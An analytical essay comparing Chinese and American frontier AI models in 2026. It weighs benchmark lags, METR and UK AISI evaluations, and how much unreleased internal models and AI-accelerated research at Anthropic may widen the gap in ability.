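K3's arrival in July 2026 made the case much more widely known. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, after estimates that China was six to twelve months behind had reassured policymakers. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Artificial Analysis' index partly supports him. On that index, scaling01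 calculated a same-score lag of 1.2 months for K3 and a trend-line lag of 2.9 months, and the Chinese trend would overtake the American one in late 2027.

The 1.2-month figure is just the time between Fable 5's release and K3's. scaling01 also distrusts the index as a measure of general ability, because agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of it. This weighting is less of a drawback for judging autonomy, though short problems don't show whether a model can finish long ones.

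Stanford's AI Index offers a less persuasive figure, putting the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web (2026). Saturated tests could explain the convergence, and converting 2.7% into months requires knowing how fast the leader was improving.

Ihle, however, found that the gap was smallest when R1 came out and has grown since. This held separately on public and private tests, which share no benchmarks. An earlier analysis of WeirdML, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, helps explain the low point. An open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4, whereas R1 followed o1-preview by only four months. R1 may therefore be an unusually favourable starting point for finding a widening gap. Epoch AI's average gap also grew, from three months (about 7 points)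 through October 2025 to four months (8 points) in early 2026, but a few release dates could easily account for a one-month rise.

METR's time horizons are equally weak evidence that the gap has grown. At a doubling time of 165 days, DeepSeek-V3 was 6.4 months of progress behind o1 in December 2024, and K2 Thinking was 8.6 months behind GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. If the second figure were calculated with METR's later doubling time of 131 days, it would be 6.8 months, and the increase would almost disappear.

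A stronger argument that the gap is widening is that a same-score lag covers only levels that followers have already reached. GLM-5.2 matched American models from February 2026 on the short hacking tasks. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever seen. UK AISI itself says that its lag figure of four to seven months doesn't show how long open-weight models will need to match those jumps. When UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 in July, it was still well below the newest American models.

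Anthropic is also improving faster, according to scaling01's estimates. It gains 25 points a year on Epoch AI's index, or 18 without Mythos Preview, compared with 16 for Zhipu and 14 for Moonshot. If those rates continued, neither Chinese company would catch Anthropic. But each company's trend line is based on only a handful of models, and Moonshot's K3 later scored almost 2 points higher than the preliminary value scaling01 used. That difference equals about a month and a half of progress at Moonshot's estimated rate.

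Both sides can be right, because the lag in months can shrink while the gap in ability grows. Suppose the leader speeds up from 14 points a year to 27 and the lag falls from seven months to five. The gap then grows from about 8 points to 11. thezvi wrote that "the months are denser now" about K3, which he guessed was six months behind.

The claim that Chinese models are catching up in months is reasonable for short hacking tasks up to June 2026 and for the everyday work that K3 does well. The evidence doesn't show a steady narrowing in general ability, and there is too little of it to show a trend in either direction for long autonomous tasks. Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October, but this can't show whether the gap in hacking has started to widen, because Epoch AI and UK AISI used different tests.

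### Unreleased American models

All these lags run from the date a leading model became public, although its developer had it earlier. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement on 7 April. If American companies also waited six weeks before releasing the models that K3 matched, and Moonshot released K3 as soon as it was ready, K3's same-score lag would be 5.8 months instead of 4.4.

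If the leader has a stronger unreleased model, the gap in ability is larger and the follower needs more time to catch up, but the same-score lag is unchanged because it depends only on when the leader first reached the follower's level. A Chinese model could be four months behind by the usual count while its developer was much further behind the model an American company was already using internally.

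METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, provides the best outside evidence on this. METR had access to the company's data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included scores for unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. The July model had therefore been finished for more than three months when METR published the study.

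METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which didn't include the newest unreleased models, was 1.7. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi thinks the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos Preview and no other change in speed, but that this explanation fails once the internal models are included.

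The table is only an illustration. It applies METR's multipliers to the frontier's speed of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, but METR used Anthropic's version of the index and studied one company.

| Leader's speed | Lag if the gap stays at 8 points | Gap if the lag stays at 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 6.9 months | 8 points |
| 21 (1.5 times) | 4.6 months | 12 points |
| 27 (1.9 times) | 3.6 months | 16 points |
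| 39 (2.8 times) | 2.4 months | 23 points |

Chinese models could be only four months behind in 2027 without having narrowed the gap in ability at all. If they were still seven months behind, that gap could have doubled.

Infobae notes that the index behind METR's estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check but argues that the details could help others go faster.

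METR attributes most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with considerable uncertainty. If that is right, companies with weaker internal models should gain less from using AI this way, and the gap in ability would tend to grow. Chinese developers could also be speeding up, and might be holding back finished models. METR's study covers only Anthropic, so it can't show how far the internal models of DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot are from their released ones.
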